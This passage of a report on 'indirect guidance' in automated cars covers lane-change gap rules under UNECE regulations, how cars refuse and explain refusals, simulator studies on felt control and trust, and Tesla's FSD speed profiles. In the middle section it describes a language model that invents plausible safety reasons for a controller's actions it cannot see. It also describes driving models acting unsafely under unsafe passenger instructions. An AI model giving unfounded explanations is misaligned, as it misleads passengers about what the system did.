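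UNECE's Regulation No. 79 on steering equipment contains a formula for this. It applies to assistance systems that change lanes when an attentive driver uses the indicator. The system has to call off the lane change if the approaching driver would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared to stay at least one second's travel behind. The formula assumes that the other driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins. The smallest acceptable gap, in metres, is:

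*S* = (*r* − *c*) × 0.4 + (*r* − *c*)² / (2 × 3) + *c* × 1

Here *r* is the speed of the approaching car, which the formula caps at 130 km/h, and *c* is the speed of the car changing lanes, both in metres per second. The first term is the distance the approaching car gains before its driver brakes. The second is the distance it gains while slowing to the other car's speed. The third is the distance that has to remain between the cars, equal to what the car changing lanes covers in one second.

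In the example, *r* is 36.1 and *c* is 30.6, so the approaching car gains 5.6 metres every second. The three terms are 2.2, 5.1 and 30.6 metres, which add up to about 38 metres, most of it from the one-second margin.

The gap has to be this large when the lane change begins, not when the user makes the request. With EMMI's first design, the user holds the input for 1.5 seconds. Regulation No. 79 then requires the lane change to begin 3 to 5 seconds after the driver uses the indicator. If the car starts as early as the regulation allows, 4.5 seconds pass and the approaching car gains 25 metres. The table shows what happens to two requests made with slightly different gaps.

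| | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the user starts to push | 70 m | 60 m |
| Gap after the 1.5-second hold | 62 m | 52 m |
| Gap when the lane change could begin | 45 m | 35 m |
| Gap required | 38 m | 38 m |
| Braking needed from the approaching driver | 1.3 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² |
| Decision | Granted | Refused |

The approaching driver could slow gently for the first lane change but would have to brake almost as hard as in an emergency for the second. To the user glancing in the mirror, the two would look nearly the same.

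The required gap grows quickly with the difference in speed. A car stuck behind a lorry at 80 km/h needs a gap of 60 metres if another car is approaching at 130 km/h, and the user would have to start pushing when the gap was still about 122 metres. Unfortunately, users are particularly likely to want to change lanes in this situation.

#### What 1.5 seconds cost

At 110 km/h, the car covers about 46 metres while the user holds the input. This hardly matters for the lane change, because the approaching car is moving too and gains only 8 metres in that time. It gains twice that distance during the wait for the indicator.

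The delay from the hold matters far more for hard braking. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared after the hold, it needs another 93 metres to stop, so it covers a third of the total distance before it starts to slow down. A car that has detected the hazard will brake without waiting for the user, but if it has missed the hazard, the hold delays the only input that could help. This is a good reason to make the hold shorter for the brake than for the other controls, even if that causes some accidental braking.

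### Refusals the user cannot see coming

Regulation No. 79 is an imperfect model for indirect guidance, because it is written for cars whose driver is paying attention. Under it, the system must cancel a lane change if the driver is not holding the wheel when the change begins. UNECE's Regulation No. 157 is closer to EMMI's case, because it covers Level 3 cars that keep their lane and change lanes by themselves.

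Its gap rule uses the same braking limit and one-second margin. The assumed reaction time is 0.4 seconds if the car has had the approaching vehicle in full view for at least a second while moving towards the lane marking, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. The longer time increases the gap in the example from 38 to about 43.5 metres. The car should also try not to make the approaching driver brake at all, especially if the lane change isn't urgent. A request made out of unease would rarely be urgent in this sense.

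When a lane appears to be empty, Regulation No. 157 also requires the car to assume that a vehicle is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling towards it at 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to 160 km/h. On a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the sensors of a car travelling at 110 km/h would need to reach about 68 metres back. If they reached only 60 metres, the car would have to refuse the request, even though the lane would look clear to the user.

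The car can also refuse for reasons unrelated to traffic. Under Regulation No. 79, the system must not change lanes if dirt or snow is blinding a sensor. After each engine start, it must also wait until it has detected at least one moving object farther away than its declared minimum range. It abandons the lane change if it can no longer detect the lane markings. Regulation No. 157 requires a reason for an ordinary lane change, such as overtaking a slower vehicle, and its examples don't include a passenger's wish.

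Critics have argued that the formula makes the car refuse too many requests. In a proposal that the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs lists as superseded, Germany objected that the formula ignores how the vehicles' speeds change during the manoeuvre, and so requires gaps that hardly occur in some traffic. Germany argued that systems already on European roads under exemptions were safe, and wanted to let manufacturers use their own formulas as long as they kept the safety principle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021), a later amendment introduced a tolerance factor for critical situations, so the limit in a current system may differ somewhat from 38 metres.

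The objection matters for indirect guidance because an overly cautious check would make users more likely to switch the automation off, as Terken and Pfleging feared.

### Waiting, or doing part of what the user wants

The refused request in the example would become safe within seconds. The other car is 60 metres behind and gaining 5.6 metres a second, so it would draw level after about 11 seconds and be past a couple of seconds later. The automation could keep the request and move over once the other car has passed.

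Regulation No. 79 requires the system to drop a request if the lane change has not begun within five seconds. This is reasonable for a driver who is holding the wheel and can use the indicator again. A user who has gone back to reading a magazine would probably prefer the car to keep the request active. But a request can become outdated. If the user asked to move away from a lorry and the lorry has since taken an exit, a lane change half a minute later would be puzzling. A car that waits should therefore show that it is waiting and let the user cancel.

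The car can also grant part of a request. Suppose the user is following another vehicle at 60 km/h and asks the car to shorten the gap to one second. Regulation No. 157 requires at least 1.6 seconds at that speed, or about 27 metres. The car could shorten the gap to 27 metres, which serves the user better than a plain refusal. Similarly, if there is no room for a lane change, the car might still be able to move to the far side of its own lane.

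Driving models that take instructions in plain language handle unsafe or illegal requests poorly. You et al. gave seven systems six instructions that conflicted with safety or the law, such as parking in an occupied bay, following another car by less than one second, or cutting in dangerously. The systems did what was forbidden in only three of the 42 runs, but only 11 runs counted as safe. A system that does not obey an unsafe instruction may therefore still drive unsafely.

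In two of the six cases, the right response was a limited alternative to what the passenger wanted, and no system found it in either case. Six cases are too few to rank the systems, but they are another reason to keep the safety check separate from the language model, because a separate check could also calculate what the car can offer instead.

The car keeps checking a request after accepting it. Under Regulation No. 157, it may abandon a lane change halfway and steer back if the situation requires it and traffic allows. The user then sees the car start to do what they asked and turn back, which needs explaining at least as much as an outright refusal.

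### After the request

Once the car has done what the user wanted, the user needs to know whether the change is permanent. Research on *intervenability* deals with this. Schmidt and Herrmann define an intervention as something users do to change an automated process temporarily. Building on their work, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes that an interface should show the possible interventions and make clear when the system has resumed normal operation. The interface should keep users from forgetting to switch back or wrongly believing that they have.

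EMMI's brake request does not meet this standard. A user who brakes from 110 to 70 km/h because of a frightening lorry also sets a new target speed of 70, and the car will not speed up again until they ask. This is familiar to someone using cruise control and watching the road, but a user who has gone back to their film may not notice. A car that automatically returned to its previous speed once the lorry was gone would be more convenient, though it might alarm some users. A short prompt asking whether to resume the previous speed would avoid both problems.

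### How should the car explain a refusal?

When a system cancels a lane change under Regulation No. 79, it must show a visual warning and add a sound or vibration. If the driver cancels it, the visual warning is enough. The system does not have to give a reason. An attentive driver can usually see the reason in the mirror. A driver who has been reading would have to work it out without having followed the traffic, and may suspect that the car is faulty.

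An alert alone can make matters worse. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) describes a person's first ride in a Level 4 car. As another vehicle merges from the right, the car pulls left and swerves from side to side because of a braking fault. The system refuses the user's request, completes the manoeuvre and announces that it has a brake malfunction and is trying to correct it. The user is not physically harmed, but now knows that the brakes are faulty and that they can do nothing about it, and has no idea whether the car will cope. A frightened user may find it more useful to know what the car will do next than what caused the problem.

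*VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing driving agents, includes written rules for how an in-car assistant should refuse passengers' requests. The assistant should decline the unsafe action, politely give a clear reason and offer a safe alternative. If a passenger wants to open a door while the car is moving, it suggests stopping first. If they want to watch a video while driving, it offers music or radio. Separate software blocks these actions even if a passenger persuades the assistant to allow them.

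These rules also work well for lane changes. In the example, the car could announce that another car is approaching on the left, so it will wait about 15 seconds before moving over. If the lane is likely to stay busy, it could offer to move to the right within its own lane or to drop back.

#### Is the stated reason the real one?

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* describes a simulated taxi that is meant to explain its actions only when they clearly conflict with the passenger's request for a safety reason. A controller trained by trial and error drives the taxi through a town. One language model compares the car's current action with the request, and if it finds such a conflict, a second writes one or two reassuring sentences. For example, when the taxi slowed down although the passenger wanted to go faster, the explanation was that it was approaching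 a traffic light.

The researchers found that such explanations worked best when the car delayed or overrode a request for safety reasons, and added little when it was only making small adjustments. But they judged this by reading the explanations themselves, and no passengers took part. They also tested the first step, in which a language model interprets the request, on 33 requests. The model got 32 right but mistook a request to stop for a wish for a more careful ride.

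A more basic problem with these explanations is that the language model has no access to the controller's reason for slowing down. It receives the request, the action and a summary of the surroundings, and picks the most safety-relevant thing nearby as the reason. If the controller braked for some other reason, or by mistake, the passenger would still be told something plausible, such as that the car slowed for a traffic light. The summary also leaves out anything more than 50 metres away. That limit is sensible in town but not on a motorway, where the car that forces a refusal may be farther back.

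A fixed rule like the gap formula does not have this problem. When it leads to a refusal, the reason is the calculation, for example that the gap would be 35 metres and has to be 38. The car can give this reason in a simple message and show the approaching car on a display, so that the user can compare the display with the mirror. The display built in the EMMI project, which showed the vehicles the car had detected, would suit this purpose. If the approaching car is missing from the display, the user also knows to trust the check less.

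#### Before or after?

The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. Research Live's *Put your trust in an automated car* reports a simulator experiment in which 32 people tried four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation followed by the chance to approve or reject the action. People trusted and liked the car more when the explanation came before the action. Their anxiety and mental workload did not differ across the conditions.

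For indirect guidance, this suggests that the car should announce a lane change before it moves, even though the user asked for it. Several seconds may have passed since the request, and the user may be reading again. How the result applies to refusals is less clear, because the experiment was about actions the car had chosen itself. When the car refuses, there is often no action to announce, and the user is already waiting for an answer. The car could signal immediately that it has recognized the request, then give the reason for refusing once the check is complete. This would at least keep the user from wondering whether they had pushed hard enough.

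## Does indirect guidance restore the feeling of control?

Indirect guidance partly restores the feeling of control. In simulator experiments, people felt more in control of an automated car when they could request changes than when they could only watch it drive, but less than when they drove themselves. The evidence that making requests also raises trust, which was EMMI's aim, is much weaker. Enjoyment and workload also need separate attention, because a control can make a drive both more fun and more tiring.

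### How much of the feeling returns?

Siebert, Radtke and colleagues (2019), in *Adjustable automation and manoeuvre control in automated driving*, had 42 students each go through a series of traffic situations under three conditions, in varying order. In one, the students drove with the wheel and pedals. In another, the car drove and they watched. In the third, the car drove, but they could use a joystick between the seats to make it change lanes, overtake or adjust the gap to the vehicle ahead. A recorded voice announced which manoeuvre each situation called for. After each condition, the students rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

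| Statement | Driving manually | Automated, with joystick | Automated, only watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was always in control of the situation." | 3.48 | 2.50 | 1.52 |
| "I felt that I could always intervene in time." | 3.62 | 2.29 | 1.76 |
| "If an accident happens I am responsible." | 3.45 | 3.14 | 2.12 |

The joystick restored half of the control that the students felt they had lost to the automation. It restored only about a quarter of their confidence that they could intervene in time, and that difference was not statistically significant. Siebert and colleagues find this reassuring, because people who took the joystick for an emergency control might use it to try to dodge a crash.

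Felt responsibility recovered the most. With the joystick, students felt almost as responsible for a possible accident as when they were driving. Siebert and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it probably is at Level 2, where the driver has to supervise. Under indirect guidance, however, the automation is responsible for driving safely. A user who feels responsible for a crash but doubts that they could prevent it has a worry that the car was supposed to remove.

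The students also had less influence than they thought. The researchers told them that the car recognised different joystick movements as different manoeuvres, but any movement triggered the manoeuvre the researchers had planned for that situation. The students therefore controlled only the timing of lane changes. Only the gap control worked as described. Felt control still rose by a full point, which recalls Glass and Singer's button. Siebert and colleagues did not check whether any students noticed the deception.

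The car also carried out every request. A real system has to reject some, so it would probably restore less than half of the feeling of control.

When the students could set the gap, their choices varied widely, which is a good reason to let users choose it. They also followed more closely with the joystick than with the pedals. Siebert and colleagues suggest that the joystick, which changed the gap in steps of a tenth of a second, let them settle on the shortest gap that still felt comfortable. With pedals, a driver who brakes slightly too hard drops well back and has no reason to close up again. Letting users set the exact gap they want may therefore reduce their safety margin, unless the automation enforces a minimum.

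### More fun than watching, and more work

The voice in that experiment told students what to ask for, whereas the 24 participants in *The Joy of Collaborating with Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wiegand, Holländer and colleagues, 2020) decided for themselves whether to step in. The figures below come from *Strong Together* (2020), evidently a draft of the same paper.

The simulated car met two situations in which it was more cautious than a human driver would be. At a zebra crossing, it waited 30 seconds for a pedestrian who had no intention of crossing. At a junction, it waited for a large gap in the oncoming traffic before turning left. Participants went through both situations under four conditions:

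- They only watched.
- They could take over at any time by pushing a lever, and hand back in the same way.
- They could press "Go" or "Stop" on a touchscreen.
- They could open a dialogue on the touchscreen, in which the car explained what it was waiting for and asked, for example, which gap to take.

Both touchscreen versions are forms of indirect guidance, though they are called something else. The car acted on the user's wish but stayed responsible for avoiding accidents, and it would not turn into a gap that was too small.

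| | Watching | Go and Stop buttons | Dialogue | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.65 | 3.76 | 3.85 | 4.28 |
| Stimulation (−3 to 3) | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Attention required | 12.1 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 56.9 |
| Overall workload | 16.9 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 42.1 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 3.13 | 2.04 | 2.25 | 2.08 |
| Total time | 185 s | 139 s | 152 s | 140 s |

Making requests closed about four fifths of the gap in autonomy between watching and taking over, whereas the joystick restored half of felt control. The two experiments measured different things, though, since users can feel that a car respects their wishes without feeling in charge of it. Taking over still scored significantly higher on autonomy than either touchscreen version. Six comments were that the buttons gave too little control, and one participant thought they gave only the illusion of it.

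Participants found all three ways of stepping in significantly more stimulating than watching. Taking over and the dialogue also gave them significantly more pleasure, but the study reports no such gain for the buttons. In the overall ranking, the buttons and taking over nearly tied for first.

Guiding the car by touchscreen also took effort. Overall workload was more than twice as high with either touchscreen version as when watching, and not much lower than when taking over. Participants had nothing else to do, so they could easily spare the extra attention, but someone in the middle of a film might find the same interaction a nuisance.

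The study's setup favoured the guidance controls. The researchers asked participants to reach their destination as quickly as they comfortably could, but the automated car drove slowly. Slowness was by far the most common complaint about the automated drive, with 13 comments. Part of the enjoyment was probably relief at getting moving again, so the controls would have improved a less cautious car by less.

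### How much do users want to do?

*Bridging system limits with human–machine-cooperation* (2024) examined how much of the driving people are willing to do in exchange for influence. Thirty-six people with an average age of 45 played games on a tablet while a simulated Level 4 car drove them through a town. Five times per drive, the car could not interpret what another road user was doing, so it stopped and asked for help. In one scene a pedestrian waved it on, and in another an oncoming driver flashed their headlights at a narrow point in the road.

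Here the car prompts the user for help, as in the approval designs. The researchers did not measure the feeling of control. They compared four ways of helping. Participants could press a button once and let the car do the rest, hold down the handbrake switch to keep the car moving at 15 km/h, set the speed with a lever while the car steered, or drive through the scene themselves. Most ratings used a 16-point scale.

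| | Button | Held switch | Speed lever | Driving manually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience (median) | 14 | 14 | 12.5 | 11 |
| Mental demand (average) | 6.2 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Feeling of safety (median) | 12.5 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Trust (median) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Participants who ranked it last | 10 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The more participants had to do, the less convenient and more demanding they found the task, but their trust and feeling of safety hardly changed. These four outcomes should therefore be considered separately.

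The button got the most first places, but the held switch was less likely to displease users: 27 of the 36 participants ranked it first or second, and only four ranked it last. This is possibly because participants could stop the car at any moment by letting go of the switch, without steering. Miller thought that such a guarantee made control reassuring, and an ordinary request doesn't provide one. If this explanation is right, a request to stop that the car always grants as soon as it safely can might reassure users more than several requests that it may refuse.

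Participants' preferences also depended on the scene. When the pedestrian waved the car on, more than twice as many participants switched from their overall favourite to a less involved method as to a more involved one. In the other four scenes, more switched to a more involved method than to a less involved one. Participants cited an unsafe situation 27 times as their reason for preferring to drive manually.

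This is awkward for indirect guidance, because people want the most direct control where a sudden takeover would be most dangerous. Wanting it did no harm in this experiment because the car had already stopped and nobody was in a hurry, so participants had time to look around before driving. A user who wants direct control at 110 km/h would not have that time.

### More control, but no more trust

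EMMI's final study, run in November and December 2023, is the most direct test of indirect guidance. Twenty-eight people aged 18 to 66 each spent three hours at RWTH Aachen University and took four automated motorway drives in a simulator that moved with the simulated car. Twenty-one had no practical experience of automated systems.

In the baseline drive, participants could neither influence the car nor see what it had detected. In another, a display called Blackprint showed them data from the vehicle. In the other two, they could make requests, once with the steering wheel and once with the stick, after a short practice drive for each. The order of the drives was random.

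Every drive included five situations chosen to test trust. Four resembled those in the earlier expert test: roadworks, a lorry driving off-centre, a vehicle cutting in and a tailgater. In the fifth, the car had to change lanes to take an exit.

After each situation, participants rated their trust and distrust from 1 to 7 and said what they would have liked the car to do differently. After each drive, they completed longer questionnaires on trust, anxiety, perceived safety, willingness to use such a car, and user experience, with extra questions on mode confusion.

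With indirect guidance, participants felt significantly more able to influence the drive than in the baseline. RWTH Aachen University reports *F*(1.49, 29.78) = 23.60, and chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 0.1% of the time. These numbers imply that the type of drive accounted for about 54% of the variation in the ratings, after adjusting for some people giving higher ratings throughout, which is a large effect. Dividing the second number in the brackets by the first gives 20, one less than the number of people in this kind of analysis, so the result seems to be based on 21 of the 28 participants.

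None of the other measures (trust, distrust, anxiety, perceived safety, willingness to use the car and user experience) differed significantly between the baseline and either form of indirect guidance, or between the baseline and the display. In the project's abstract, RWTH Aachen University says the systems had a positive influence on user experience, but its own test results do not support this.

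The university does not give separate ratings for the wheel and the stick, so the ratings do not show which design is better. More than half of the participants preferred the wheel, mainly because it was familiar and intuitive. Those who preferred the stick found it easier and more precise.

Almost everyone said they would use the display, and participants said it raised their trust, but their questionnaire answers showed no significant rise in trust or in willingness to use the car. Asking people what helps them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether it did, and the same caution applies to enthusiastic comments about controls.

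#### Why trust may not have moved

RWTH Aachen University's main explanation is a ceiling effect. Participants trusted the car from the start, so their ratings had little room to rise. The simulator was safe, and the simulated car made no mistakes.

A more serious problem is that the simulated car never made a mistake. The argument for indirect guidance assumes a user who does not know whether the car has noticed the lorry. In this simulator it always had, and participants could soon learn this because they met the same five situations in four drives. Those who did were right to trust the car, with or without a stick. The university suggests testing the designs with imperfect automation, because lost trust is hard to win back. Making requests might then help users when the car performs badly, but a refusal straight after a mistake might make matters worse.

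The sample was also too small to rule out a modest gain in trust. With 28 people each completing two drives, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a real change only if the average change were at least about half the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the individual changes.

Another possibility is that the ability to make requests has little to do with trust. The study repeated a pattern from EMMI's drives on real roads: people who trusted the car felt safer in it, and people who felt safer were more willing to use it, while trust had no direct effect on willingness. Participants with a wheel or stick felt they had more influence but felt no safer. If that pattern holds generally, a stronger feeling of influence would not by itself persuade more people to use automated cars.

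#### A trust gain in Delft?

In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Avgousti (2025) reports that control buttons increased trust among people who viewed them positively. Thirty-six participants rode in a simulated Level 5 car in virtual reality. An "Inform" button, which worked much like a request, made the car more cautious for seven seconds. An "Intervene" button overrode the car by reversing what it was doing, so that a moving car stopped and a stopping car drove on, even towards an obstacle.

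Every participant took the first drive without buttons, the second with buttons, and the third with buttons and explanations of the car's behaviour. Avgousti measured trust only after the last drive, so there is no rating from a drive without buttons. The reported gain is the difference between the 17 participants who spoke well of the buttons, who rated their trust at 5.03 out of 7 on average, and the other 19, who averaged 4.35.

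People who trust a car may simply be more inclined to like its buttons. The difference was also the only significant result in the thesis's six main tests (*p* = 0.047). Even if none of the six effects were real, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result.

The comfort rankings are more informative. Thirty-two of the 36 participants found the drive with both buttons and explanations the least uncomfortable. But 12 preferred having no buttons to having buttons without explanations. One of them found the buttons stressful and wrote, "I feel like I HAVE to intervene". Another participant rarely pressed the buttons but found it reassuring to have them.

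Together, these comments suggest that a control reassures people who understand what the car is doing and burdens people who do not. The fixed order of the drives weakens this conclusion a little, because participants also had the most practice by the last one.

### Can the feeling mislead?

People can feel in control and still react badly. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured participants' feeling of control and their driving in the same trials in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road at a fixed 50 km/h while supervising a Level 2 system. In every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and participants had to prevent the crash.

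The researchers compared shared control, in which the person and the automation steered together, with traded control. In traded control, a push of more than 0.2 newton metres on the wheel gave the person full control until about a second after they eased off. The person steered by hand in both, so neither counts as a request to the automation.

With shared control, participants reacted faster, kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist and needed less force. They also rated their control higher, so up to this point their sense of control matched their performance.

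Across the trials, however, participants who reacted more slowly tended to feel *more* in control, once the analysis accounted for the type of steering. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They considered complacency, in which people who feel in control relax and react late, but this fits poorly with shared control, which produced both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions. Their other explanation is that people who react late have to make larger corrections, which feel more like being in control than small ones do.

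George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between participants' behaviour and their ratings, and only one held: participants felt more strongly that the car understood them when their forces on the wheel and the automation's opposed each other less. The car did not understand them, because it was following a path that the researchers had recorded in advance. The students in Siebert's study likewise felt more in control with a joystick that could not tell one movement from another. Designers can therefore make people feel understood or in control by adjusting how a control responds. This makes ratings of felt control a reasonable measure of how pleasant a car is, but a bad measure of its safety.

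EMMI participants reported more mode confusion in the drives with the wheel and the stick than in the drives without indirect guidance. RWTH Aachen University reports no statistical test of this difference, so it may be due to chance. Confusion is less surprising with a steering wheel that no longer steers than with the stick, which the researchers chose partly because it has no function in manual driving.

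Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, address the same risk in an interface for operators who assist automated vehicles remotely. The operators give commands such as "Bypass from Left", and the vehicle carries them out. A status bar always shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant giving commands or a remote driver is in control. The operator's station also has a steering wheel and pedals for cases that commands cannot resolve. Tener and Lanir evaluated the interface with 14 experienced operators on a prototype of 175 linked screens. Such a prototype can reveal a confusing menu, but it provides only limited evidence of how it feels to command a moving vehicle.

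### What a session in a simulator can show

Simulators are good for comparing designs because every participant meets the same lorry at the same point in the drive. A difference between two drives by the same person is fairly strong evidence that the design caused it. In such comparisons, felt control rose in both the Lüneburg study by Siebert and colleagues and the Aachen study, which used different sticks, different scenes and participants of different ages. The rise was large enough for even these small samples to detect.

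Absolute levels of responsibility and trust are harder to interpret, because nobody in a simulator can get hurt. Siebert and colleagues point out that people might judge their responsibility for an accident very differently if an injury were possible, and the same goes for trust. Moving the experiment to real roads would not solve this by itself, since EMMI's participants also reported little distrust on the roads around Aachen, during a calm hour with a supposed safety driver beside them.

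Another limit is that the studies used single sessions. The stick is still new in the first hour, and people may use it partly because the researchers have just shown them how. In the Lüneburg study, a voice prompted every manoeuvre, and Siebert and colleagues say it is unclear how often people would use the joystick unprompted. Over several months, users might stop making requests once they had learned that the car drives well without them, or they might come to rely on two or three favourite manoeuvres. Those who stopped could still feel in control if knowing about the stick is enough, but only a longer study could test that.

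The participants were also a narrow group. The Lüneburg participants were 22 on average, and only about a third owned a car. Those in the 2024 study came from a panel of experienced simulator drivers who had all spent at least two hours in simulated highly automated cars. Nervous first-time users, whom EMMI most wanted to reach, are the least likely to volunteer for such studies.

*How to Design Human-Vehicle Cooperation for Automated Driving*, a review by Peintner, Escher and colleagues, reports a common expectation that cooperation will replace takeovers in most driving situations because it improves driving performance and user experience. The review adds that it remains unclear how these concepts would apply in real driving.

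An experiment that settled the question of trust would need a car that sometimes makes mistakes and sometimes refuses requests, since none of these studies varied how often the car refused. It would have to measure trust in every condition, including one with no control and one with a working override. To detect a gain in trust of a fifth of a standard deviation with the same reliability as before, it would need about 200 participants, roughly seven times as many as EMMI's final study had.

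## What do cars on the road offer, and what does the law allow?

Several cars on the road already accept requests, although their makers do not call them that. Most of the controls for making them belong to Level 2 systems, whose drivers have to watch the road and could carry out the request themselves. Robotaxi passengers do not have to watch the road, but they can request much less.

| Control | Automation level | Must the user watch the road? |
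|---|---|---|
| Tapping the indicator to start a lane change | Level 2 | Yes |
| Setting a speed and following distance | Levels 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Choosing one of Tesla's speed profiles | Level 2 | Yes |
| Indicating early so that a Tesla takes a different turn | Level 2 | Yes |
| Telling a Tesla a new destination | Level 2 | Yes |
| Pressing a robotaxi's "Pull over" button | Level 4 | No |
| Changing a robotaxi's destination | Level 4 | No |

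The table has no Level 3 row. Few Level 3 cars have reached customers. German regulators approved one of the first systems, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for motorways in 2021. The user could watch a film while it drove but had to take over to change lanes.

The lane change triggered by the indicator stalk is the commercial feature most similar to EMMI's lane request. In cars with General Motors' Super Cruise or Ford's BlueCruise, the driver taps the stalk, and the car changes lanes if it finds a gap. The driver must also check the gap. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers such systems, treats them as Level 2 and requires the driver to supervise both the system and the surroundings. If the car doesn't change lanes, the driver can look in the mirror to see why, then wait or steer across by hand.

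### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route on ordinary streets as well as motorways. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and NHTSA pointed out in a letter to Tesla that the company's manuals require an attentive driver at all times. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, suggested that drivers could text in some traffic, although Tesla's manual tells them not to use handheld devices. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Fortune (2025) that condoning texting at the wheel undermines the purpose of these features.

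Until autumn 2025, FSD drivers could choose how far above the speed limit the car would go, and could adjust this mid-drive with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. In Terken and Pfleging's terms, the control was both a setting and an ad hoc request. A driver could leave it at 10 km/h over the limit for months, then turn it down when snow started to fall.

Tesla removed this control in October 2025 with version 14 of FSD. According to the release notes, reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’*, the car would work out a suitable speed from the driver's profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, and the scroll wheel would change the profile instead of the speed. Electrek (2026) lists the five profiles, from slowest to fastest, as Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max.

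A profile also determines how the car drives. According to the later notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7*, a page from an app for Tesla owners, Sloth chooses lanes more conservatively than Chill, and Mad Max changes lanes more often than Hurry. Each step up the scale brings both more speed and more lane changes, so a driver cannot choose to go fast but stay in one lane. Many owners think the profile should determine the style and the driver should determine the speed, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute.

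The profiles also change with software updates. The same report describes owners who found Standard too fast and others whose cars drove below the speed limit in Mad Max. A driver who has learned how Standard drives may have to learn it again after the next update, a problem that setting a numeric speed did not have.

According to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026), the owner's manual changed the default profile for first-time FSD users from Standard to Sloth. This protects newcomers from a fast drive they did not ask for, but it does not help experienced drivers who find Sloth too slow and Standard too fast.

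#### "An anti pattern"

On 3 August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, wrote on X that "Max speed control is an anti pattern" (quoted in Teslarati, 2026). In software, an anti-pattern is a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves. He added that Tesla was working on learning users' "implied preferences" better. Based on this post, news outlets reported that Tesla had confirmed it would not bring the speed setting back. Elluswamy did not say so outright, but Teslarati inferred it and wrote that he had "essentially confirmed" it. The inference is reasonable, since companies rarely restore a feature that they have just called a mistake.

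Elluswamy gave no reasons for his view, but one could argue that a comfortable speed depends on traffic, road width and weather, so a fixed margin above the limit is often wrong. If the car learned how fast each driver likes to go on each kind of road, nobody would need to adjust anything. The study co-written by Porsche engineers pursued a similar idea, in which the system learned from the drivers' interventions.

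Learned preferences still leave out wishes that people cannot express in advance. In the forum post *FSD v14 max speed workaround*, a Cybertruck owner, browncowboy, listed freezing rain, snow, winding canyon roads and poor visibility as reasons to cap the speed. Most drivers rarely face these conditions, so the car would have few examples to learn from. The owner had found a setting that still capped the speed, but no lower than 50 mph, which doesn't help in a snowy town. This is a single, unconfirmed post.

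A system that learns from interventions also needs the driver to intervene first. If the car is going too fast in the rain, the driver has to brake at least once, and perhaps many times, before the system learns a preference they could have set by turning a wheel.

#### Did drivers take over more?

Owners say they did. According to Teslarati, drivers commonly disengage FSD because of unsuitable speeds, and the Chinese report describes owners who often have to leave the automated mode for that reason. Tesla's controls make this plausible. Pressing the accelerator has long raised a Tesla's speed without switching off the automation, whereas pressing the brake switches it off. A driver can therefore speed the car up and stay in the automated mode, but to slow it down has to pick a slower profile or take over.

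Some drivers pick a slower profile. An owner quoted by Torque News complained that Standard changes lanes aggressively and often exceeds the speed limit, and described frequently switching to Chill or Sloth in response. Switching profiles is a request rather than a takeover, because the car keeps driving. This remaining form of guidance gives only coarse control, but it still prevents some takeovers.

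Others stop using the system for part of the journey. In an opinion piece in July 2026, a writer for Electrek argued that a preset cannot account for what a driver knows about a particular street, and concluded that until the setting returns, "I'll keep FSD on the highway and drive the side streets myself." Terken and Pfleging had warned that users might do this.

The complaints are good evidence that a missing request can lead to a takeover, but weak evidence of how often this happens. Owners who are happy with the profiles have little reason to post about them, and nobody outside Tesla has published takeover rates for the same drivers before and after October 2025.

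Electrek (2026) reports that FSD 14.3.2 required drivers to choose a reason after each takeover from a menu of "Preference", "Discomfort", "Critical" and "Navigation". The next version, in May 2026, changed the options to "Navigation", "Parking", "Critical" and "Other". A driver who braked because the car was going too fast for their taste now has to choose "Other", along with drivers who had any other unlisted reason. Tesla can still see the car's speed at the moment of the takeover, but it can no longer count the takeovers that drivers attribute to preference or discomfort.

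The same update added a counter that shows how many miles the driver has covered since last taking over. If the counter works as an incentive, a driver with a long streak might put up with a speed they dislike. That is harmless when the dislike is a matter of taste, but a Level 2 driver is supposed to intervene whenever in doubt, so a counter that rewards them for not intervening is a questionable design.

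The speed itself can be a safety problem. Machnig (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD* that, in a Belgian study, FSD recognised 30 km/h zones but often drove through them at 44 km/h, with more than twice the kinetic energy of a car at 30. Compared with a control marked with a sloth symbol, one marked in km/h would better serve drivers who want to keep to 30.

These takeovers differ from the ones EMMI was designed to prevent, because FSD drivers must watch the road and so know roughly what is around them when they brake. The mechanism would be the same in a car whose user had been reading, but that user would not know what was around them when they lost patience.

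### Speaking to the car

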